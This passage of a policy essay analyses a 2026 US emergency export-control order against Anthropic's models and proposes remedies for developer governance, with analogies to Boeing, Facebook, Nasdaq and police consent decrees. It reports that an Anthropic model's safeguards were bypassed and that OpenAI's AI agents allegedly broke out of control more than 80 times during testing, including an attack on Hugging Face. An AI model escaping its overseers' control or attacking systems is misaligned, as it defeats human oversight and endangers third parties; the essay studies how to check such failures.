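Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Under the regulations' *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

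The department's best argument that access to a model is an export concerns distillation, in which someone trains a copy of the model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify as technology, which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use controlled items.

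Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments strained. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version, so the possibility of copying has not been enough to trigger the rule before. Lutnick's letter also placed controls on the models themselves, not on particular answers.

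The department's own record also weakens its case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The critics have the stronger argument. Even if they are wrong about remote access, the military-intelligence rule covers a list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians.

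Congress also asked about procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters don't require one (S&P Global 2026). That may be true of the military-intelligence rule, but his answer doesn't obviously cover the emerging-technology provision. Two Democrats and two Republicans had already pointed out that this provision has its own interagency and public-notice process, and had asked whether the department followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from a model they might have needed to repair, a practical mistake that a review might have caught.

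The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter four days later. Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing unit. Nobody outside the government has seen that evaluation. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear what CAISI could have found in June that justified the order.

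No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A department that lifts an order within three weeks can usually avoid such a ruling.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI said this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

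OpenAI formally made its own decision, since nobody ordered it to act, but it did so two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's pathway. A request backed by that threat is an override in practice, because the government decides when the release goes ahead.

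The staged release was still better than the order against Anthropic. Nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6, so a delay disrupted less than a recall, and the partners could use the model in the meantime. But OpenAI couldn't know what would satisfy the government. *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay by a former White House staff member who shares the administration's worries about catastrophic risk, argued that the administration didn't know either. It warned that officials without a standard will keep answering "no".

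The framework that the executive order required could have solved this. The administration reportedly finalised it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a "trusted partner" or limits how long such partners may keep a model to themselves. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other, without anyone finding out.

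The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what officials worry about. That reason doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long they may take, or how a company can challenge the decision.

### Was Anthropic's governance at fault?

No official publicly alleged a structural failure at Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking came closest, telling Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the model or paused access. Sacks accused it of putting a consumer product before safety. In terms of the five questions, these are complaints that Anthropic knew of a fault and wouldn't correct it. But a one-day disagreement between the two sides about how serious the fault was isn't evidence of a lasting defect, and Anthropic corrected the fault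 within weeks.

A second complaint, about foreign access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, came closer. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive the model. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House first threatened export controls over this kind of foreign access a couple of weeks before the order.

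If Anthropic had no proper check on who received its most dangerous model, that would be a structural failure worth investigating, but nobody has shown that it lacked one. A source close to the company said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked, and Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access during the talks about the order (Albergotti, 2026, in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

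The order therefore has to rest on imminent danger, and the government has a respectable case on that ground. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the general public, so Fable 5 was safe only if its safeguards held. Two days after the launch, a credible tester that had invested at least $13 billion in the company warned the White House that the safeguards had partly failed. Officials checked with the NSA and asked for a voluntary fix before issuing the order. Amodei may have been right that the flaw was minor, but he was judging his own product. A developer can switch off a hosted model, but that makes a danger less imminent only if the developer is willing to do it. A mistaken suspension would cost some weeks of revenue, whereas nobody could undo an attack on a hospital or a bank.

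The critics' best reply is that the suspension protected nobody. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

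If they are right, the error-cost rule counts against the order no matter how large the possible disaster, because suspending the model would prevent almost none of the loss if attackers can get the same help from other models on the market. The government could answer that a minor bypass may lead to a worse one, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. The NSA may also have known more than Amazon's report contained.

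Based on public information, officials had reasonable grounds for suspending Fable 5 for a few days while somebody tested the claim. Reasonable grounds is the standard of proof proposed earlier for briefly delaying a release. The case for keeping the model offline weakened as results came in from other models, but the order did not require officials to reconsider.

Critics also suspected that a grudge motivated the order, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the company was challenging the label in court. Sacks denied any connection. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

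### Rotten poultry and dangerous mines

American law has long let officials act first and hear the owner afterwards. The leading case is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1908. City health inspectors told a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The warehouse refused, and the city stopped deliveries to and from the building. The company argued that the Constitution entitled it to a hearing before anyone destroyed the food. It added that there was no hurry, because the poultry was in cold storage and would keep for three months.

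The Court ruled for the city. Justice Peckham noted that someone might remove the food during a hearing, even if it was guarded. But the inspectors' opinion didn't settle whether the poultry was rotten. The owner could sue afterwards, and whoever had destroyed the food would have to convince a jury that it had been unfit to eat.

The rule is fair because of that later lawsuit, but an AI developer can't count on being able to bring one. Federal law shields the government from most claims for damages over discretionary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a company would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Suspending a hosted model is milder than destroying poultry because the company can switch the model back on, but it can't recover the lost time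 on the market. That time matters because, as Hyperdimensional notes, developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale.

It is also harder to prove that an AI model is dangerous than that a barrel of chicken is. Two inspectors will usually agree on whether chicken smells spoiled, but Anthropic and the White House disagreed about whether the same report described a weapon or routine defensive work.

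Congress wrote a better version of the rule for surface mines in 1977. If a mine poses an imminent danger, inspectors must order it to stop, without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The operator can ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days. The order lapses after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine.

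### What an emergency order needs

These cases and the events of June suggest five requirements for an emergency order against a developer. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, proposed a similar list after the shutdown in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, including a stated threshold, written reasons and a way to contest the decision.

| Requirement | The order of 12 June | Met? |
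|---|---|---|
| A named danger | Lutnick cited possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, without supporting facts; officials discussed the bypass by phone | Partly |
| The narrowest workable scope | Two models only, but all foreign nationals, including allies and Anthropic's own staff | No |
| An expiry date | "Until further notice" | No |
| Prompt review | Talks with officials within days, but no independent reviewer | No |
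| Stated conditions for lifting | A procedure for seeking a licence; no public test for ending the order | Not at first; partly by 30 June |

A company can't remove a danger that nobody has described to it. Officials seem to have been concerned about both the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards and suspected Chinese access to Mythos. A better safeguard on Fable 5 would not address the suspected access to Mythos. The authority can put the technical details in a confidential annex, but it should tell the company everything it needs to fix the problem and briefly explain to the public why it acted.

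The scope was too wide from the start. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organisations, which he could have done on the first evening. He might also have required that cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 go to an older model, as they now do when a safeguard blocks them. If nobody could yet tell which requests were dangerous, that might not have worked, and taking all of Fable 5 offline for a few days would have been the narrowest measure available.

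An expiry date makes officials justify extending an order, rather than leaving the company to persuade them to lift it. A judge or a panel from outside the department that issued the order should review it, with clearance to read secret evidence. In Anthropic's case, officials had been meeting the company's engineers since the first weekend, but those officials were reviewing their own decision.

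The conditions for lifting the order caused the most confusion. Sacks wanted the flaw fixed, while others reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods. According to Transformer, one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which Anthropic could do nothing about. The final terms went beyond the emergency because they covered future models. Anthropic may not have minded much, since it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. But an authority that has found no fault in a company's governance shouldn't use an emergency to gain ongoing supervision of the company.

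Suppose Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for ten days, except for the staff repairing it, and had given the company Amazon's report and the NSA's comments. CAISI would test any new safeguard within three days of receiving it, and the order would end once the safeguard blocked the reported technique at an agreed rate. A judge would hear Anthropic's objections within five days. Lutnick would need stronger evidence than he had on 12 June to renew the order. A suspected leak of Mythos to China would need a separate order with its own evidence.

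Export law requires none of these terms, so Congress would have to write them. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Disclosure and access to the courts would have helped in June. A congressional override would probably come too late in a ten-day emergency.

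## Repairing a developer's governance and handing control back

An emergency order can hold off a danger, but it doesn't change the company. If the authority has found a structural failure, somebody has to change who makes the risky decisions and later judge whether to trust the company with them again. American regulators and judges have tried this with a stock market, an aircraft maker, a social network, police departments and a prison system, and have generally been better at taking control than at giving it back.

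### Five ways to change who decides

A *monitor* is an independent person who checks that a company carries out the reforms an authority has ordered. In a *receivership*, a court puts an outsider in charge of the whole organisation.

| Measure | What it can fix | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board committee | Objections that stop at the chief executive's desk | Part-time members know only what managers tell them |
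| Monitor | Reforms that a company accepts and then neglects | The monitor checks documents instead of decisions |
| Separate safety function | Safety staff whose pay and promotion depend on product managers | The separated staff hear about new projects too late |
| Removal of officers | An executive who overrode a sound control | The successor has the same powers and the same incentives |
| Receivership | Managers who can't or won't obey an order | The receiver runs the organisation badly, or never leaves |

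Committees, monitors and separate safety staff help a warning reach someone who can act on it, but they don't help much if that person doesn't want to act. Authorities then start to consider removing people.

Removing an executive often changes less than other remedies, though it attracts the most attention. In 2018 Elon Musk settled a securities-fraud case by giving up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years, but he remained its chief executive and largest shareholder. Musk later asked a court to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts at OpenAI and to unwind the company's restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. If Musk had won, the staff who reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023 might have resisted again. Removal works best when a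 single executive broke a good rule and hid it, but if the rules allowed the conduct, the authority should change them first.

### A regulator that also ran the market

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) policed American stockbrokers and also owned Nasdaq, the market where many of them traded. In 1994, when shares traded in eighths of a dollar, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of the 100 busy Nasdaq stocks they examined almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. That kept the gap between the buying and selling price, which is the dealer's profit, at a quarter of a dollar or more.

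In August 1996, after a 19-month investigation, the SEC filed disciplinary charges against the NASD and settled them the same day. The NASD neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* called this the agency's harshest action ever against a stock exchange. The SEC charged the NASD with ignoring the dealers' alleged collusion. Its accompanying report examined how much influence the dealers had inside their own regulator.

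The settlement aimed to reduce that influence. According to the SEC's release (1996), the NASD had to insulate its staff from its members' commercial interests and give the public a larger role on its boards. Professional hearing officers would take over disciplinary hearings. A new internal audit office would report only to the board of governors, and an independent consultant would report to both the board and the SEC on whether the NASD was keeping its promises. The NASD also agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better market surveillance.

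Earlier that year, during the investigation, the NASD had begun moving its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary, as a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended. The settlement made that separation much harder to reverse, and the NASD eventually sold Nasdaq.

Dealers' spreads on Nasdaq then fell by about 30%. This was probably due mostly to new trading rules that made dealers compete with their own customers' orders, which the SEC began to phase in across the whole market in January 1997. The governance reform may have helped keep spreads down, but nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. Even after the reform, the SEC again criticised the NASD's oversight of Nasdaq in 2005, and warned self-regulators to take particular care when they give market and regulatory functions to separate bodies. Staff who work separately from a business may also hear less about what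 it is doing.

An AI developer could copy the useful parts fairly easily. A board committee could hire the head of safety and set the safety staff's pay, and the internal auditors could report to the same committee. Managers would also have to lose the power to eliminate the safety function through reorganisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July and then began rewriting the framework that team had been responsible for. Under such an order, OpenAI would have had to tell the authority before it changed anything.

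### Boeing and the last signature

Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA lets some manufacturers issue these certificates themselves, through a unit inside the company that represents the agency. It took this power away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of problems with production quality. FAA inspectors then issued the certificate for each aircraft.

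In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the four bolts meant to secure it. The aircraft was about ten weeks old. The FAA had taken over issuing every MAX certificate more than four years earlier, but this fault arose in the factory before that final step, and interior panels then hid it. After the blowout, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, a limit that Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing’s self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025) describes as still in place in September 2025.

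That month the FAA began to give the power back. From 29 September, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) expected this to free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and to check that employees could report problems without fear of retribution. It gave up part of a late check to do more of the early ones, which was the right response to the missing bolts.

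Alternating weeks also let the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors with its own. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they would have found fewer faults. Over eight months the findings were comparable, and the FAA (2026) returned the power in full for both models from 20 July 2026, while keeping its own inspections and audits. Boeing's wider authority to act for the agency runs for three years from June 2025, so the company will have to qualify for it again in 2028.

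The test had a weakness, since Boeing knew which weeks were its own and could have told its inspectors to be strict. It is still the best model here for handing control back, because the FAA looked at how Boeing made the decisions it wanted authority over, in ordinary conditions and alongside the government's own decisions. Handing control back also took almost seven years for the MAX.

### A privacy committee for Facebook

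The Federal Trade Commission had already tried using an outside assessor at Facebook. Under a 2012 order about broken privacy promises, the accounting firm PwC reviewed the company's controls every two years. In 2017 PwC judged the controls effective for a two-year period in which Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The breach affected up to 87 million people.

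In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much tougher order, which a federal judge approved the following April. The board had to form an independent privacy committee. A separate nominating committee would choose its members, and only a supermajority could remove them. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and he could not dismiss its privacy compliance officers on his own. The FTC gained the right to approve the assessor, who now had to gather evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said.

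Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. They objected, among other things, that it didn't change the company's incentives. Zuckerberg kept a majority of the shareholder votes, and the business still made its money by using people's data to sell advertising.

In May 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. The FTC proposed to stop the company, by then called Meta, from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and went to court to challenge the FTC's power to change the order. In 2024 a judge refused to halt the FTC's proceedings while that challenge continued.

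The second assessor seems to have done its job, unlike the one in 2017. The committee is harder to judge, because outsiders can't see which decisions it changed. But the order did not specify what restrictions would follow if the assessor reported serious faults, so the FTC had to propose new ones and then fight for the right to impose them. An AI authority could avoid some of that by writing the restrictions into the original order, when the company is most anxious to settle.

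### The attorneys general and OpenAI

California and Delaware rewrote part of OpenAI's governance before any of the company's models had escaped. In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI needed Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to object to its plans, although neither could run the company. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, on conditions.

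The most important ones concern the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) created it, Altman was a member and the committee only made recommendations to the board. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out a stronger body:

- The committee can require safeguards for a model, "up to and including halting the release", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
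- It oversees safety in both development and deployment, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over what the business does about safety and security.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors learn about safety.
- The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

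Zico Kolter, the chair, said in an interview carried by The Independent (*Who is Zico Kolter?*) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. So their main effect was to make those powers harder to take away. OpenAI's executives must also be available to meet California officials every quarter. The nonprofit has to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

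The conditions have some large gaps. They include the power to halt a release, but the summer's break-outs happened during testing. The approval right may also cover tests, since the committee oversees development, but the contract that defines that right isn't public. The agreement provides no monitor. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. Paul Christiano's appointment in September, about six weeks before the deadline, met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. That makes two of eleven directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website.

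Two less obvious provisions could also weaken the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, so investors could remove the more cautious ones. The nonprofit also receives extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favor faster growth even though it is meant to slow OpenAI down.

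The committee has formally delayed releases at least twice, as Kolter said in court in May. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell a reporter whether it had ever held up a release, so the public learned of the delays only because Musk had sued. Nobody has said whether the committee took part in the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Since the attack on Hugging Face, the attorneys general have mostly turned to other powers. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware has served one too. On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint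 for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, but not its charity law.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and has answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory has found (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). No court has tested the allegations. If the figure is right, the July attack is one of a long series, which would be much better evidence of a structural failure than the attack alone.

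OpenAI promised in 2025 to give California timely information about its operations. If Bonta's account is fair, that promise was too vague to get him the incident logs, and a monitor with a right to read them would have been more useful than the quarterly meetings. An injunction could still require such a monitor.

### What court orders did to police departments

None of these cases has a control group, but police reform comes closer to having one. Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to sue a police department for a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. Many of these suits end in a *consent decree*, a settlement that a judge enforces, usually with the help of a monitor. Dozens of departments have been through the process, so researchers can compare them with each other and with departments that the government left alone.

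Two studies found benefits from consent decrees. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation*, tracked civil-rights lawsuits against 23 police departments between 1990 and 2013 and found that the suits fell by roughly a quarter to a third. Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, found about 29% fewer killings by police where a decree came with a court-appointed monitor. Federal intervention without both a decree and a monitor had no comparable effect.

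Crime figures are less encouraging. Rushin and Edwards (2017), in *De-Policing*, found that some kinds of crime rose in cities under federal intervention compared with other cities, mostly in the first years. In *Policing the Police* (2020), Devi and Fryer studied the investigations that come before decrees. Crime fell slightly after most of them, but they estimate that the five investigations that followed incidents of national outrage, in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Ferguson and Riverside, led to almost 900 additional homicides over two years. In Chicago, officers' recorded contacts with the public dropped by nearly 90% in the month after the investigation was announced, though the city introduced a much longer form for recording stops at about that time.

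The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things at different stages. They could even have a common cause, since an officer who stops fewer people will get into fewer fights, attract fewer lawsuits and catch fewer criminals. A Harvard team led by Christopher Stone reported in 2009 that Los Angeles officers were making more stops under their decree than before it, while their use of serious force had declined, which suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

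Estimates of the benefits of federal oversight are probably a little too high, because the government picks police departments after unusually bad years and some of them would have improved anyway. The gains also may not last. Chanin (2015) looked at departments after oversight had ended and found that reforms had survived in some cities and faded in others.

### Losing the habit of judgement

Some officers responded to investigators by doing less, and a developer's safety staff could respond to a monitor the same way, by running fewer hard tests. An authority that counted only incidents would mistake this for progress. It should also measure how much work the staff do, such as how many attacks the testers attempt and how many objections they raise.

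Staff may also come to rely on the monitor. When an outsider has to approve each release, the company's own committee has little reason to review it carefully, because the committee expects the outsider to catch mistakes and take the blame. If the authority hands control back after a year, the committee's members will have gone that year without making a difficult decision. The monitor also has an incentive to be too cautious, since the public will blame it for an accident but hardly ever for delaying a useful product.

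The best protection is to have the company's committee write down its decision and reasons before it learns what the monitor thinks. This takes slightly longer, but it keeps the committee in practice and produces a record of how often it and the monitor agree. The monitor should also stay out of decisions that the defect doesn't affect.

### Why receivership fits badly

Receivership is the extreme case of lost judgement, because the outsider makes all the decisions. Courts use it when an organisation has failed to obey them for years. A federal judge found that poor medical care in California's prisons was causing about one needless death a week. In 2006 he put a receiver in charge of all prison health care, with the power to hire, fire and spend over the state's objections. Care slowly improved. In 2015 the receiver began returning prisons to the state one at a time, starting with Folsom,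 and could take a prison back if its care got worse. The receivership was still in place in 2025.

A frontier developer would be much harder to take over than a prison system. Its researchers can leave for a competitor within days, and the government would then have the developer's computers but few people who understand what is running on them. A receiver would also be hard to find, because most people with the necessary skill work for one of the company's rivals or own shares in one. And a receiver normally has a duty to preserve the value of the business, which at an AI company means releasing more models.

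When an American bank fails, the FDIC can often sell it to another bank over a weekend, and the customers barely notice. Selling a reckless developer's best model to a competitor would only move the danger and leave fewer companies in control of the technology. Receivership could also give the government possession of a very powerful model without a legislative vote.

If a developer goes bankrupt or its leaders walk out, somebody has to guard the model weights while creditors argue over them. It seems sensible to let a court appoint a custodian with a narrow role, who could keep the servers secure and serve existing customers but not train or release anything new.

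### Giving control back in stages

An authority should write the conditions for its own departure into its first order. Police decrees often require a department to stay in compliance for two years, but oversight in Oakland, which began in 2003, lasted for more than two decades. In 2021 the Justice Department decided to limit monitors' fees and said that courts should hold a hearing after five years on whether to end a decree. OpenAI's agreement with California has no end date and no test for ending it, which is reasonable for a charity's permanent rules but would be a bad model for a repair order.

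The criteria should describe what the repaired control does. A criterion like "the company has adopted a monitoring policy" is too easy to meet. For a failure like OpenAI's in July, better criteria would be that monitoring runs during every cybersecurity test, that the person on duty can stop a run without asking permission, and that the board's committee sees each incident report unedited within two days. The authority shouldn't add new demands later unless it finds a new defect.

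Control could then return in the stages below. The periods are suggestions, and an authority would have to adjust them to the defect.

| Stage | Who makes the risky decision | When the stage ends |
|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | The monitor | The company has built the missing control, and it works in a first drill |
| Parallel decisions | The company decides first in writing; the monitor can still refuse | Six months and 30 decisions or drills, with no serious error by the company |
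| Trial | The company; the monitor reviews the records afterwards | Twelve months without a relapse |
| Ordinary law | The company | The order has lapsed |

The number of decisions matters because a bad control can pass a short test by luck. A control that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten decisions without a failure (0.9¹⁰), but only about a 4% chance of getting through 30. Boeing finishes dozens of aircraft a month, so the FAA collected enough cases in eight months. A developer may release only a handful of important models in a year, so drills have to supply the rest of the cases. Outside testers could stage a break-out and time how long staff take to stop it. They would give no warning, so the company, unlike Boeing, wouldn't know when it was being tested.

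The order also needs *relapse triggers*, events that send the company back a stage. Four would cover most of the ground:

- Staff take longer than the agreed limit to stop a dangerous run.
- Managers change a threshold after they have seen the results.
- The company withholds a record from the monitor.
- It dismisses the head of safety without the committee's consent.

If a developer relapses, the outside authority should take back control only over the kind of decision that went wrong, and the developer should be able to dispute this before a judge within days. Honestly reported near misses shouldn't count as relapses, or the developer will stop reporting them.

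The whole order should lapse on a fixed date, perhaps three years after it begins, unless the authority proves to a court that a defect remains. This will sometimes free a company too early, but the authority keeps its ordinary powers and can start again with better evidence, including a record of every drill the company failed.

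## Replacing self-regulation across the industry

A repair order changes only one company, so if competition is pushing every developer to take too much risk, the remedy has to reach all of them. Amodei (2026) made this argument about his own industry in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that limits on the pace of development would need the other companies to join.

### A game between two developers

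Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, can each release a new model cautiously or race to release it early. If both are cautious, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it takes customers from the other, so the racer earns $16 billion and the cautious developer earns $4 billion. If both race, neither gains customers and each earns $10 billion.

Each developer that races also adds a 3% chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and emergency restrictions. Each racer therefore lowers each company's expected result by $3 billion. The table gives those results in billions of dollars, with Alder's first.

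| | Birch is cautious | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is cautious** | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| **Alder races** | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder earns $3 billion more by racing. Birch faces the same choice, so both race and earn $4 billion each, although each would earn $10 billion if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If an authority forces only Alder to be cautious, the chance of a disaster falls from about 6% to 3%. But Alder's expected result drops from 4 to 1 while Birch's rises to 13, so Alder has good reason to fight the order and Birch has no reason to change.

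Now suppose a rule covers both companies, and a developer that races can expect to pay $5 billion in fines.

| | Birch is cautious | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is cautious** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| **Alder races** | 8, 1 | −1, −1 |

Caution is now more profitable whatever the other company does. Any expected fine above $3 billion would have this effect, but if officials catch only half of all violations, the fine itself has to exceed $6 billion. The EU could fine a developer with €30 billion in turnover at most €900 million. On these numbers, a power to block the early release would work better than a fine, because it would take away the extra customers that make racing attractive.

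Suppose a foreign rival outside the rule races while Alder and Birch obey it, adding its own 3% risk and taking $3 billion of sales from each of them. Alder and Birch would each have $7 billion in sales less $3 billion for the risk, which leaves $4 billion. If they dropped the rule and raced to keep their customers, each would have $10 billion in sales less $9 billion for the combined risk, which leaves $1 billion. The rule therefore leaves both companies better off as long as the rival takes less than $6 billion in sales from each.

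So the strength of the "China won't stop" argument depends on how far ahead American companies are and how long a rule would delay them. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A rule that delayed them by 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and it might do so again with the next model. A government can limit the damage by applying its rule to everyone who sells in its market, as the EU does, and by restricting exports of advanced chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first.

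The example makes the generous assumption that a disaster would hurt the developers badly. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and most of the victims would be people outside the company. If a disaster cost Alder and Birch nothing, each would earn 10 whether both raced or both were cautious. They would then have no reason to ask for a rule, though the public would need one even more.

### Why the developers can't simply agree

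Two companies that both prefer joint caution could in theory sign a contract to hold back a product, but such agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law because they may harm customers as much as price-fixing does. In his September essay, Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit looks weak on the public facts, because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement and several executives saying they favour the same thing doesn't amount to one.

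If plaintiffs proved an agreement, safety would be a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the society couldn't reopen the question.

Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A statute would be cleaner than either, because a company that obeys the law isn't making a deal with its competitors. It would also bind developers that didn't want to join a voluntary agreement.

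### Auditors and nuclear operators

Two American industries regulated themselves in the late twentieth century with very different results.

Accountants wrote their own auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed one another's work. A Public Oversight Board oversaw this system, but the profession funded the board and in 2000 refused to pay for a review of whether firms were independent of their clients. Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. At about that time, Deloitte finished its review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave the firm a clean report. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

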